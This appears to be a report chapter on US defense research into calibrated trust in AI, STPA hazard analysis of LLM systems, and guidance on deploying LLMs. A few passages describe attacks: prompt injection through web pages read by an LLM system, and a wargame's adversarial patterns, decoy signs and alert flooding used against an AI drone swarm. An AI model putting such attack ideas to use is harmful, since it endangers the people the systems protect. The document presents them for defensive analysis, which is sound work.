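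Matching the operator's acceptance rate in fog to the classifier's 60 percent reliability is usually the wrong target. Suppose the operator, working alone, identifies 75 percent of objects correctly in either weather, and is just as accurate after rejecting an output. If they accept 85 percent of outputs in fog and reject the rest at random, they get about 623 of 1,000 objects right. If they accept 60 percent, still rejecting at random, they get 660. If they ignore the classifier, they get 750.

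In clear weather the same operator should accept every output, which would give 900 correct answers instead of about 878. So the operator undertrusts the classifier slightly in clear weather, losing about 22 correct answers, and overtrusts it badly in fog, losing about 127. A single questionnaire at the end of the week would average the two. The classifier's confidence scores could help the operator choose which outputs to check, but only if they remain accurate in fog.

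Razin and Alexander describe a real case with a similar pattern. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air defense system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had enough time to examine the radar tracks and stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Before the war, the Army had tested it against aircraft in a few intercepts, tens of live passes and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked. Razin and Alexander acknowledge that many other factors contributed, but the system's success against missiles gave its operators little reason to trust it around friendly aircraft.

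### Why the Pentagon started CaTE

Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, announced the center in August 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*, she wanted to bring together researchers, testers and purchasing officials and give industry common standards for the evidence it supplies. The day before, the deputy defense secretary had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and the department was about to buy such systems faster than it was learning to test how people would use them.

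The pilot had about $20 million. Sablon expected to fund it through fiscal 2024, hoped to sustain it in the 2025 budget, and suggested that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office might take the work on standards further. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* warned that even defining a trustworthy system could be hard.

The SEI leads the center, and its partners include an Army weapons laboratory. In its 2024 announcement, Carnegie Mellon University said that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust. CaTE was to develop methods for producing evidence about a system, along with measures of how far people should trust it. It would test systems with human operators in live exercises, simulations and mixtures of the two.

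In *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, Sablon (2025) divided the work into four areas: a framework of metrics, experiments with military users, education, and designing for ethics and security from the start. She also listed an academic test center for autonomous systems as a second part of CaTE, alongside the one at the SEI.

CaTE and its partners published several documents in 2025, the latest in August. It is unclear whether the center still has funding in late 2026. The standards it was meant to supply were still missing two years after its launch. In September 2025, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* described the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

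### A guidebook for autonomous weapons

CaTE's main publication is a guidebook on lethal autonomous weapon systems that contain machine learning models, which Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice released on April 11, 2025. Mellinger also co-wrote the SEI's founding list of eleven practices. The Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon in 2012 as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by a human operator, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs the design, testing and use of such weapons, but not unarmed vehicles or autonomous cyber tools.

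According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a set of research notes, the guidebook covers development and testing, and emphasizes both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. It draws on emerging practices, metrics and tools to give recommendations and observations on how to discuss trust and ethics and build them into a design. Two companion guides cover designing human-machine teams and planning tests of how people and AI work together.

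Covering trust and trustworthiness together makes sense for these weapons, because the fog example does not directly apply to them. When a weapon picks its own targets, the operator relies on it by deciding whether to launch it, where, in what weather and for how long, and whether to call it back, rather than by accepting or rejecting each output. A tester could record those decisions and compare them with the weapon's measured performance in the same conditions. If operators launch it as readily in fog as in sunshine, and it misidentifies vehicles in fog, they overtrust it, even if their written answers suggest otherwise.

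The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that government test teams join at the start of development and help make the requirements testable. It advises them to test calibrated trust and human-machine teaming while designers can still change the system and planners can still change how forces will use it, to avoid the risk of costly rework. For example, if an early trial showed that operators overtrusted a classifier in fog, designers could make it withhold answers in poor visibility, or commanders could restrict its use. Both changes would be slower and more expensive after fielding.

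*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposed checklists for the evidence a program should gather before operators use the system. Pomales and Charnetzki did the work at MITRE for the Pentagon's developmental testing office. The test lead goes through each checklist with the program manager and other experts. One checklist covers whether end users helped write the requirements, whether the requirements define how the system should behave outside the model's safe limits, and whether users can report problems and correct the model.

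Testers then use the answers to choose their tests. If the requirements state the hardware's limits, testers check performance up to those limits. If not, they push the hardware until it fails and record what that means for its use. If the program has documented how to swap in a new model, an AI specialist reviews the procedure. Otherwise, the testers ask for a demonstration.

These checks take little effort and a second reviewer could repeat them, but they assess the development process and don't measure operators. A program could satisfy every item and still field a classifier whose users accept 85 percent of its outputs in fog. The slides' definition of trustworthiness is also a poor fit. Pomales and Charnetzki took it from a NIST glossary, and it concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so a secure system that often mistakes buses for tanks could meet it.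 However, they also cite NIST's broader list of characteristics and planned pilots to validate the approach.

### Choosing data for the place of use

The data that developers choose also affects how much users later trust a model, because it determines the accuracy figure users hear. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps a team can take while collecting and preparing data. It gives each step's strengths, weaknesses, preconditions, expected outcomes and open-source tools, and describes competing methods side by side. The guidance comes from academic literature.

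Three of the authors had worked on a related problem at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes, 2024) argued that data scientists should divide and transform their data with the deployed environment in mind, and that they need knowledge from experts in the field of use to do so.

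The fog classifier shows why the division matters. Suppose 95 percent of the available images show clear weather, and the developers set aside a random tenth for testing. The test images will have roughly the same mix, so the classifier will score about 88.5 percent. An operator who hears that figure and accepts 85 percent of outputs seems well calibrated. But on a mission with fog half the time, accuracy falls to 75 percent. If an analyst had told the developers about the fog, they could have tested clear and foggy images separately and given the operator an accuracy figure for each.

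### What 114 soldiers did

The most substantial published fieldwork under CaTE comes from the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Fought two scenarios on paper, first without robots and then with those the Army might have in 2030 and 2040 |
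| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled and watched four kinds of drone, including live fire |
| Simulation | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Tried out vendors' systems for three weeks, by day and night, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
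| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed robot (6) |

The researchers wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from studies of civilians or of young military personnel with little operational experience. Soldiers at West Point advised them, and they built the questionnaire around a comparison between the AI and a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier. The questions were about tasks in which mistakes can kill people, such as providing covering fire and not shooting friendly troops.

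They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If the questionnaire measured trust well, the groups should have matched recognizable parts of trust. Three of the four groups could be interpreted as covering whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it contained favorable questions about trust that ran opposite to what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

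The sample was small for the method. The analysis used a total of 67 soldiers from three events, and another 67 soldiers might have produced different groups.

The live-fire event had the most interesting design because it could have shown whether trust followed performance. The researchers assigned the soldiers to three groups that used the drone with different levels of success. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it adjusted its sights and finished a round of practice. The failures probably helped the soldiers judge how far to trust the equipment, but they left the researchers with little data for a comparison.

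The simulation reused the terrain and some of the errors from earlier events. In it, the researchers measured the soldiers' performance, their reliance on the weapons, and their stated trust. The paper gives no results for these measures, so it doesn't show whether soldiers relied on a weapon more when it worked better. The team was still processing its data and recordings, and hoped to finish with future CaTE funding. The project has so far produced a useful archive and a frank report on a flawed questionnaire, but has not published a measure of calibrated trust.

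A fuller experiment would follow the outline in Schumeg's 2023 Army slides. Operators and the AI would first perform the same tasks separately, so that researchers could compare the AI with the operators' manual skill. Soldiers would then use the AI at several levels of reliability while researchers recorded their trust and the effect on their performance.

### The dispute over trust as a test target

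Trust is hard to measure, as the Army's questionnaire shows. Razin and Alexander count more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology and over 60 proposed measures for AI and autonomous systems. They also separate trust in a system's competence, trust that it will follow laws and norms, and trust that it supports the user's goals. A soldier might think an armed drone is accurate but still object to letting it choose targets, and a single score would hide that difference.

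A more serious objection is that a developer can raise trust without improving the system. Giving a machine human features can make people more forgiving of its errors. Razin and Alexander cite research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the system, although explanations are supposed to help users judge an AI's answers. A contractor rewarded for high scores on a trust questionnaire could raise them by making the interface friendlier.

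Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally gain from maximizing trust. Their example is Tesla, which in early 2022 was the company people trusted most to develop safe self-driving cars, while its vehicles accounted for 91 percent of crashes involving such technology. The crash figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than its rivals, and its cars reported crashes automatically, which many others did not.

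*Letting Go of the Numbers* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2024), the slides for an SEI keynote, describes a trustworthy system as one that is robust and secure, that engineers have built for a specific use with suitable data, and whose capabilities people understand. This description leaves out the user's feelings. A tired operator can still misuse a system with all these qualities, so somebody has to study the operator too.

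The best reply to the objection is to test reliance. Testers can log each output, whether it was correct, the conditions, and what the operator did with it. They can then compare the joint results of the operator and the system with the results each gets alone. A friendlier interface that led operators to accept more errors in fog would worsen the joint results, so a contractor could not improve them just by making the system more likable. Razin and Alexander likewise want testers to aim for calibrated trust and never for maximum trust.

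This answers the second objection better than the first, because reliance is also difficult to measure well. Testers need the correct answers, which they may have in a simulation but seldom in combat. They also need many decisions from each person. If an operator accepts 17 of 20 outputs in fog, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true acceptance rate runs from about 64 to 95 percent. Pooling operators narrows the interval but can hide an operator who accepts everything. Rare disasters like the Patriot shootdowns are unlikely to occur in an exercise unless testers deliberately create the conditions for them.

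People also rely on machines for reasons unrelated to trust, including workload, orders and the knowledge that a researcher is watching. Interviews and questionnaires can help explain why an operator accepted a bad output, which helps in deciding whether to change the training, the screen or the staffing. They also give commanders some warning that soldiers may refuse to use a new system, before researchers can observe how much soldiers rely on it.

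Testers would have to repeat the measurements whenever the system changed. If an update raised the classifier's accuracy in fog from 60 to 90 percent, an operator who kept accepting 85 percent of its outputs would no longer overtrust it, and would do slightly better by accepting all of them.

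## Hazard analysis for systems that contain AI

Engineers can thoroughly test a model and measure how much its operators trust it, yet still miss harm caused by interactions between the system's parts. An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. Since 2024, data scientists in the SEI's CERT division have used System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed at MIT, to look for ways such accidents could happen.

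### Accidents without a broken part

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 meters above the surface. In a less serious case, a rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed on the state's ferries, which moved the cars while their engines were off, so drivers could not drive them ashore.

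Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, estimates how likely each part is to fail, and combines the results. This works well for pumps and valves. Leveson and Thomas argue that it works poorly for software and people, because their mistakes don't follow a stable probability distribution, and that it can't find accidents in which no part failed.

AI systems can cause the same kind of accident. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, examined a health system that used a model to choose patients for extra care. Developers had trained the model on insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. The system automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. But some groups use less medical care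 than they need, so their claims understate how ill they are. Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees doctors often and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other has trouble reaching a clinic and will cost $7,000. If the model predicts both costs exactly, it has zero error, but the program may still admit only the first patient. An accuracy score compares the model's output with the target its developers chose, so it can't show that they chose the wrong target. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more broadly that engineers should focus on the safe use of AI in a system rather than on "safe AI", and should find out how the system works and fails as well as test it.

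Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 cases of harm or near harm from a public database of AI incidents and sorted them into 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Injury and property damage were the most common losses, often because a moving machine came too close to something. People also lost freedom or income, usually after a decision-support system led to a penalty or a withheld benefit. None of these losses or hazards was specific to AI, so an analyst can start from lists that safety engineers already use, although AI may bring them about in new ways.

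### Four steps, applied to military orders

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, acts on some process and receives feedback about it. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried the method on three AI systems, including one that predicts sepsis in premature infants, and found that STPA's steps needed only a few adaptations.

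The SEI's first public example was an LLM system for military planners. A single planning order can exceed 100 pages. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) asked whether a system that answers questions about orders could save planners time without creating new dangers. The convoy and its routes below are invented for illustration.

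The analysts begin by defining losses and hazards. A loss is the harm they want to prevent, and a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to it. In Schulker's analysis, the loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer. A stricter analysis would define the loss as the casualties or failed mission that might follow, because some bad decisions do no harm and analysts need to know which ones matter.

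In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they get. In Schulker's system, a planner sends a question through a remote interface. An embedding model turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retrieval agent uses the vector to find relevant passages, and the LLM writes an answer from them. The planner is supposed to oversee the output, and drawing the diagram makes the analysts ask what the planner sees. If the screen shows only the answer, the planner has almost no feedback about whether the retrieval agent found the right passage.

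The third step is to go through each action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. A control action can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions. By their wording, eight describe something missing, five something wrong and four something late.

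| Kind of unsafe action | From Schulker's list | The same idea in a specific situation |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The retrieval agent does not provide relevant records that exist | It leaves out an amendment when a planner asks about the paragraph it changes |
| Wrongly given | The LLM gives a non-factual response | It names a closed road while a planner is choosing a convoy's route |
| Badly timed | The LLM responds too late | It responds after the convoy has left |
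| Stopped too soon or continued too long | None | It ends its answer before the last restriction on the route |

Rismani and colleagues explain that a full description names the situation that makes the action dangerous. Most of Schulker's entries omit the situation, perhaps to fit on a slide. Without it, "too late" is as hard to test as the requirement "fast" in an MLTE negotiation.

In the fourth step, the analysts work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. Suppose Monday's order sends a convoy along Route Red, and an amendment on Wednesday replaces one paragraph to send it along Route Blue. A planner asks which route the convoy should take. Monday's paragraph closely resembles the question, while the amendment consists mostly of paragraph numbers, so the retrieval agent returns only Monday's text. The LLM summarizes that text accurately and names Route Red.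 If the testers wrote their questions from Monday's order, the system could score 95 percent and still give the wrong route every time a planner asks about this convoy.

The analysts then turn the scenario into a constraint, such as "the system must not answer from a paragraph that a later order has replaced". Schulker's example constraints cover data curation, automated testing and how often to retrain. For the convoy, staff could merge each amendment into the order before loading it, and software could automatically test the system with a question about every changed paragraph. The team could also set a time limit for loading new orders and test it with a quality attribute scenario in MLTE.

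Telling planners to check each answer against its source would not be enough here, because the source, Monday's paragraph, supports the wrong answer. Walsh and Schulker found a similar weakness in the health program, where doctors could have trusted the model too much or shared its bias. They recommended, among other things, predicting a better measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymized results so that outsiders could spot unequal treatment.

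### Choosing what to measure

Schulker also used the 17 unsafe actions to sort through published tests for LLMs. Developers had large collections of benchmarks, along with principles, toolkits and testing practices, but little guidance on which mattered for a particular use. He made a grid of the unsafe actions against classes of metrics and marked where a metric was relevant to an action.

The grid showed that some popular classes of metrics were unrelated to the losses the planners cared about. It also showed that the research literature on LLMs offered no help in measuring cyber and information security risks, such as the LLM disclosing information it was not meant to share or the system letting in unauthorized users. The comparison dates from January 2024, so an analyst would now need to redo it with current tests. The approach is useful because it starts from the harm and works back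 to the measurement, whereas teams often start with whatever benchmark is available.

Schulker, Walsh and Emil Mathew presented the method to a wider audience in a 2025 blog post, *My AI System Works…But Is It Safe to Use?*, which appears under the SEI's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering* topic. In an October 2025 podcast, Schulker and Walsh discussed STPA with their colleague Thomas Scanlon. The SEI introduced the episode by warning that even an LLM system on an agency's own servers is vulnerable to hostile prompts left online for its search engine to find. In such a prompt injection, the search engine and the LLM may each work as usual, and the danger comes from connecting them without a constraint on what a web page can make the system do.

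Walsh and Schulker followed this with a webcast in April 2026, which GovEvents' *When Performance Isn't Enough* advertised. SEI (2026) said the webcast would cover failures caused by design flaws and unsafe interactions as well as by broken components, and would give practical advice on design, testing and operation. The emphasis had therefore moved from one LLM application to AI systems in general.

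At least one analyst outside the institute has built on the 2024 talk. Charnetzki (2025) combined STPA with published lists of generative AI risks and derived six critical scenarios for other teams to adapt:

- A malicious user succeeds in producing malicious content.
- Someone uses the system for an unauthorized purpose.
- The system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt.
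- Nobody notices an unacceptable output.
- A user notices one but can't correct it.
- A user relies on the system too much or too little.

Half of these depend on what users do after the model answers, which a benchmark of the model alone would not measure. A ready-made list saves work, but a team that relies only on it could miss hazards specific to its own system, such as the retrieval agent failing to find an amendment.

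### A wargame over a drone swarm

William Young, a former Air Force wing commander, created STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. It follows the same steps but includes attackers among the causes of an unsafe action. The reasoning is that accidents and attacks often involve the same design flaw, so one change may prevent both. For example, a constraint that stops the planners' system from using an outdated paragraph might also stop it from using a forged one.

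*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, March 2026) describes an exercise in which attackers used system theory too. A Blue team defended an imaginary base where one person supervised a swarm of surveillance drones through an AI agent. A computer vision model looked for intruders, and other software flew the drones. A Red team tried to defeat the system without knowing how it was built. The paper doesn't give the size of either team or the members' backgrounds.

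Blue carried out an ordinary STPA-Sec analysis and chose defenses. Red began with the losses it wanted to cause, then worked out what any such system would have to do, including planning a mission, avoiding obstacles and recognizing things worth reporting. The five responsibilities Red identified were all in Blue's design. Both teams listed the same four losses, but Blue put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while Red put loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards mostly matched, but Blue missed that a drone could become uncontrollable.

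Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks on the alerting function. In each, Red wanted the drone not to issue an alert while an unidentified person was present.

| Red's attack | Blue's defense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly troops | Friendly troops carry printed tags that a camera can read | Attack fails |
| Put patterns on intruders that make the vision model miss them | Blue considered training on such patterns and filtering images | Needs a practical test |
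| Create ambiguous signs elsewhere so that the drone leaves its route to investigate | None | Attack succeeds |

The successful attack works even if the vision model makes no errors. The designers wanted the drone to investigate ambiguous signs, and Red used that behavior to draw it away from the real threat. Other ideas included draining a drone's battery, stretching very thin wires across its path, and sending the operator more alerts than one person could handle. These ideas address a complaint by Sinha and colleagues at the SEI that teams testing generative AI often attack only the model.

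Red devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to Blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52 percent), and 10 of the 21 (48 percent) at least partly succeeded. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and helps attackers look beyond the AI component, and that wargames help identify which defenses need further testing.

The attack that drew the drone away supports looking beyond the AI component. The evidence that the analysis helps defenders is weaker, because Blue missed slightly more than half of the attacks and no other team defended the same system with a different method. The published totals also don't show whether the attacks Blue anticipated were the ones that failed, which would be the most direct evidence that the analysis helped. The exercise appears to have taken place on paper. Walsh and colleagues call for a practical test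 of the patterned clothing, yet their totals have no category for undecided attacks. Both teams also used versions of the same method, so they may have overlooked the same weaknesses, which an ordinary intruder would exploit.

### When talented engineers do it badly

An STPA analysis can include only the hazards and scenarios that somebody on the team thinks of. The steps prompt people to ask good questions, but an analyst who knows nothing about military orders would probably not think of the amendment. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient.

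*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes a government-funded STPA of an important information system. A talented engineering team spent several years on it, with disappointing results. An audit compared the work with J3307, an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025. Of the 70 items in the audit, 57 scored zero, meaning the team had not addressed them. Ten scored one out of three, one scored two, none scored three, and two did not apply. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. It had no experienced facilitator, formal training or plan for the analysis.

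Thomas and Young acknowledge that the low scores are partly unfair because the standard did not exist for much of the project. They contrast the project with the work of an Air Force team that spent one to two weeks applying STPA before a flight test of an AI-flown aircraft. For a first project, they recommend two to five days of training and an experienced facilitator.

This is sensible advice, but it comes from one of STPA's developers and the creator of its security version. If supporters attribute every poor result to poor execution, no result can count against the method. It is also a weakness of the method that capable engineers could misapply it for years without noticing. Rismani and colleagues wrote a guideline to make the method easier for people without safety training, but only four people tried an early draft.

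### What it costs

Leveson and Thomas say STPA takes much less time and money than traditional methods. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) say that completing and managing an STPA analysis is time-consuming, and they built software to help. Both claims could be true, since traditional analyses of aircraft are also slow. But many AI teams do no hazard analysis, so any method would add time and expense for them.

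The work grows quickly because analysts must check each control action for four kinds of unsafe action. A system with 12 control actions therefore has 48 combinations to consider. If half are dangerous and each of those has three plausible causes, the team ends up with 72 scenarios, which someone has to review whenever engineers add a tool, change the data or replace the model. An agency whose vendor updates its LLM every few weeks would probably have to limit each review to the scenarios the update could affect.

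*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), a project of Carnegie Mellon and the SEI, reports on interviews with 11 people about hazard analysis. Its initial findings included a shortage of tools, pressure to release products quickly, and a poor fit between hazard analysis processes and modern software development. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) also reports that developers of ML-powered products seldom look for hazards in advance, and proposes using LLMs to lighten the work. An LLM could draft the 48 combinations in minutes, but people would still have to judge them, and a long, plausible draft might discourage them from looking for omissions.

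### No probability of failure

STPA lists ways a loss could happen but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Leaving out probabilities follows from Leveson and Thomas's argument that software and people don't fail at random, and it avoids false precision. But without them, a program manager with 72 scenarios has no obvious way to decide which to fix first. Martelaro and colleagues found that teams often set priorities by severity and probability, and identified better probability estimates as an opportunity for new tools.

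Engineers can measure some of the rates, but multiplying them together can be misleading. Suppose the planners' system gives an outdated answer to 2 percent of questions, and planners in a trial catch 90 percent of wrong answers. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.10, the share of wrong answers they miss, gives two undetected errors per 1,000 questions. But the trial may have consisted mostly of obvious mistakes. If planners catch only 20 percent of outdated answers, because each one includes a real quotation from an order, there will be 16 undetected errors per 1,000 questions.

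A team can use STPA to find such dependencies and then measure the rates under the conditions in the scenario. Here, that would mean testing planners specifically on outdated answers. For attacks, past rates may be a poor guide to future ones, because an enemy who discovers a weakness will use it as often as possible. The team might do better to rank those scenarios by the harm they could cause and how easily an attacker could carry them out.

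### Does it find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents without a failed component. In some cases, an accident had already happened that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause. That is a good test because it measures whether a method finds causes that matter rather than how many it lists.

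The handbook gives no figures for these comparisons and refers readers to presentations at MIT workshops. The *STPA Primer*, an earlier guide, has a chapter of project data and experimental comparisons. The claim is plausible, since a method that examines interactions should find more problems in them than one that examines parts. But the handbook's evidence comes from the method's developers and predates the wide use of LLMs.

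There is less evidence about AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for advanced AI and reported that it could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) reports that Google engineers have used STPA and its companion method for analyzing past accidents on dozens of critical internal software systems. This repeated use suggests that STPA is practical for software, but it doesn't show how many of the same problems a good design review would have found.

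The SEI does not appear to have published a trial comparing STPA with another method on an AI system. With a small change, the wargame could become one. Two Blue teams of similar skill could spend the same number of hours on the drone system, one using STPA-Sec and the other a standard catalog of attacks on AI. A Red team that knew neither analysis could then attack both designs, preferably with real drones, and the organizers could compare how many successful attacks each Blue team had failed to anticipate.

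## Guidance on acquiring and deploying large language models

An agency can use hazard analysis to find out how an LLM system might cause harm, but it also has to decide whether an LLM suits the job, how to run one on a secret network and what to demand from a vendor. The SEI started giving advice on these decisions in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. In its first project, it studied how intelligence agencies could set up and adapt their own models. Its later advice is more about buying, since agencies now get commercial models and agents from vendors.

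### The Mayflower Project

At the White House's request, ODNI began looking into uses for LLMs in the intelligence agencies. As part of that effort, it sponsored the Mayflower Project at the SEI from May to September 2023. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Using Large Language Models in the National Security Realm* (2024), a podcast episode, researchers on the project studied how the agencies might set up a stand-alone baseline LLM, customize LLMs for particular intelligence tasks, and judge whether the results are trustworthy. Mayflower is one of the few public signs that ODNI was still sponsoring SEI work three years after the national initiative began.

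In *Assessing LLMs for High Stakes Applications*, presented in April 2024, Gallagher and eleven SEI colleagues concluded that the best models of the time were not trustworthy, secure or reliable enough for high-stakes work. The team had studied how to develop, deploy and assess LLMs for intelligence reporting. The study appears to be the Mayflower work or a close continuation of it, since Gallagher also presented Mayflower's findings on the podcast.

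The team grouped the obstacles under three headings: unverified data and data leakage; the difficulty of fine-tuning models (training them further on new examples) and running them at scale; and reproducibility and assessment. "Leakage" can mean secrets escaping through a model's answers or test material getting into its training data, and an agency has reason to worry about both. Reproducibility is a problem because an LLM usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a tester who finds a mistake may be unable to reproduce it.

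Gallagher and colleagues recommended that researchers prioritize test and assessment metrics, because better metrics would show how to improve the models. This was sound advice for researchers, but it gave little guidance to an agency that wanted to use an LLM that year. The agencies started with modest uses. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, considered generative AI mostly good as a virtual assistant for searching huge amounts of material. Officials insisted that it would never replace human analysts.

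### Running a model on a closed network

Analysts can't paste secret reports into a public chatbot. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, called the idea of using ChatGPT in a secure facility a "security nightmare". It describes an alternative in which a general-purpose model is fine-tuned on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. Staff can copy an open-weight model onto that network and run it on the agency's own processors.

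Memory is the main limit. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits easily on one Nvidia A100, a data center processor with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Training takes far more because the software must also store the direction in which to adjust each parameter and a running record of earlier adjustments. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes in total, which is more than one A100 can hold.

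Engineers often get around this with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, trains two thin matrices for each large one, and adds their product to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 8 contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4 percent as many, so the training records are much smaller.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Report Summarization*, Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on such hardware was worthwhile. Eight of the nine authors had also worked on Gallagher's 2024 study. The team wanted models to summarize government archives, news and intelligence reports. Because the material was sensitive, all computing had to take place on site, and most experiments used one or two A100 cards. The team tried fine-tuning with example summaries and also without them, because many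 government archives have no summaries.

Fine-tuning improved the summaries in many cases and reduced the number of invalid or garbage ones in others. The improvement in quality is more valuable because software can often detect a garbled or empty summary and rerun the model, but a fluent summary that leaves out the main point will get through unless somebody reads the original. The study shows that an agency can fine-tune a model on a small budget, but not that it always should. The models it could run on one or two cards are much weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026.

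### Fine-tuning or retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation, the method used in the planners' system that Schulker analyzed, is another way to give a model an agency's information. Software adds relevant passages from the agency's documents to each prompt without changing the model's parameters.

Fine-tuning is better than retrieval for changing a model's writing style, but retrieval is better for changing the information it uses. The table shows how this applies to classified work.

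| What the agency needs | Usually better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in a fixed format | Fine-tuning | The model learns the pattern from examples |
| Correct use of specialist abbreviations | Fine-tuning | General training data may contain few of them |
| Answers from orders that change weekly | Retrieval | Staff replace a file and need not retrain |
| A source for every statement | Retrieval | The system can show the passage it used |
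| Different access for different analysts | Retrieval | Software can filter documents before searching |
| The ability to delete a report | Retrieval | The report remains a separate file |

Access control is probably the strongest reason to prefer retrieval to fine-tuning. Suppose an agency has 1,000 reports, including 50 that only some analysts may read. A retrieval system can check each analyst's clearance and leave those 50 out of the search for anyone who isn't cleared. If engineers fine-tune a model on all 1,000, its parameters may carry traces of the restricted reports, and no filter can reliably keep them out of its answers. The agency would have to limit the model to people cleared for every report or train a separate model for each group of analysts with the same access. With five independent compartments of secret material, there could be 32 such groups.

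Deletion raises a legal problem too. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that US intelligence rules treat information as collected when it enters a government system, retained when it is stored and disseminated when someone shares it. The rules assume that information moves in separate, traceable units that officials can tag, oversee and delete. Feldman argues that this assumption no longer holds when analysts use LLMs to process raw collection. For example, nobody can identify which parameters of a fine-tuned model hold a particular report. With retrieval, staff can delete the report and its entry in the search index, but they must also find any logs and summaries that quote it.

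Retrieval has its own security risks. *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (O'Hearn and Smith, 2026), an SEI paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, repeats Novak's warning that connecting an AI tool to a shared repository with many sources makes a spill of classified data more likely. A filter works only if someone has labeled every document correctly. A summary of several documents may also reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

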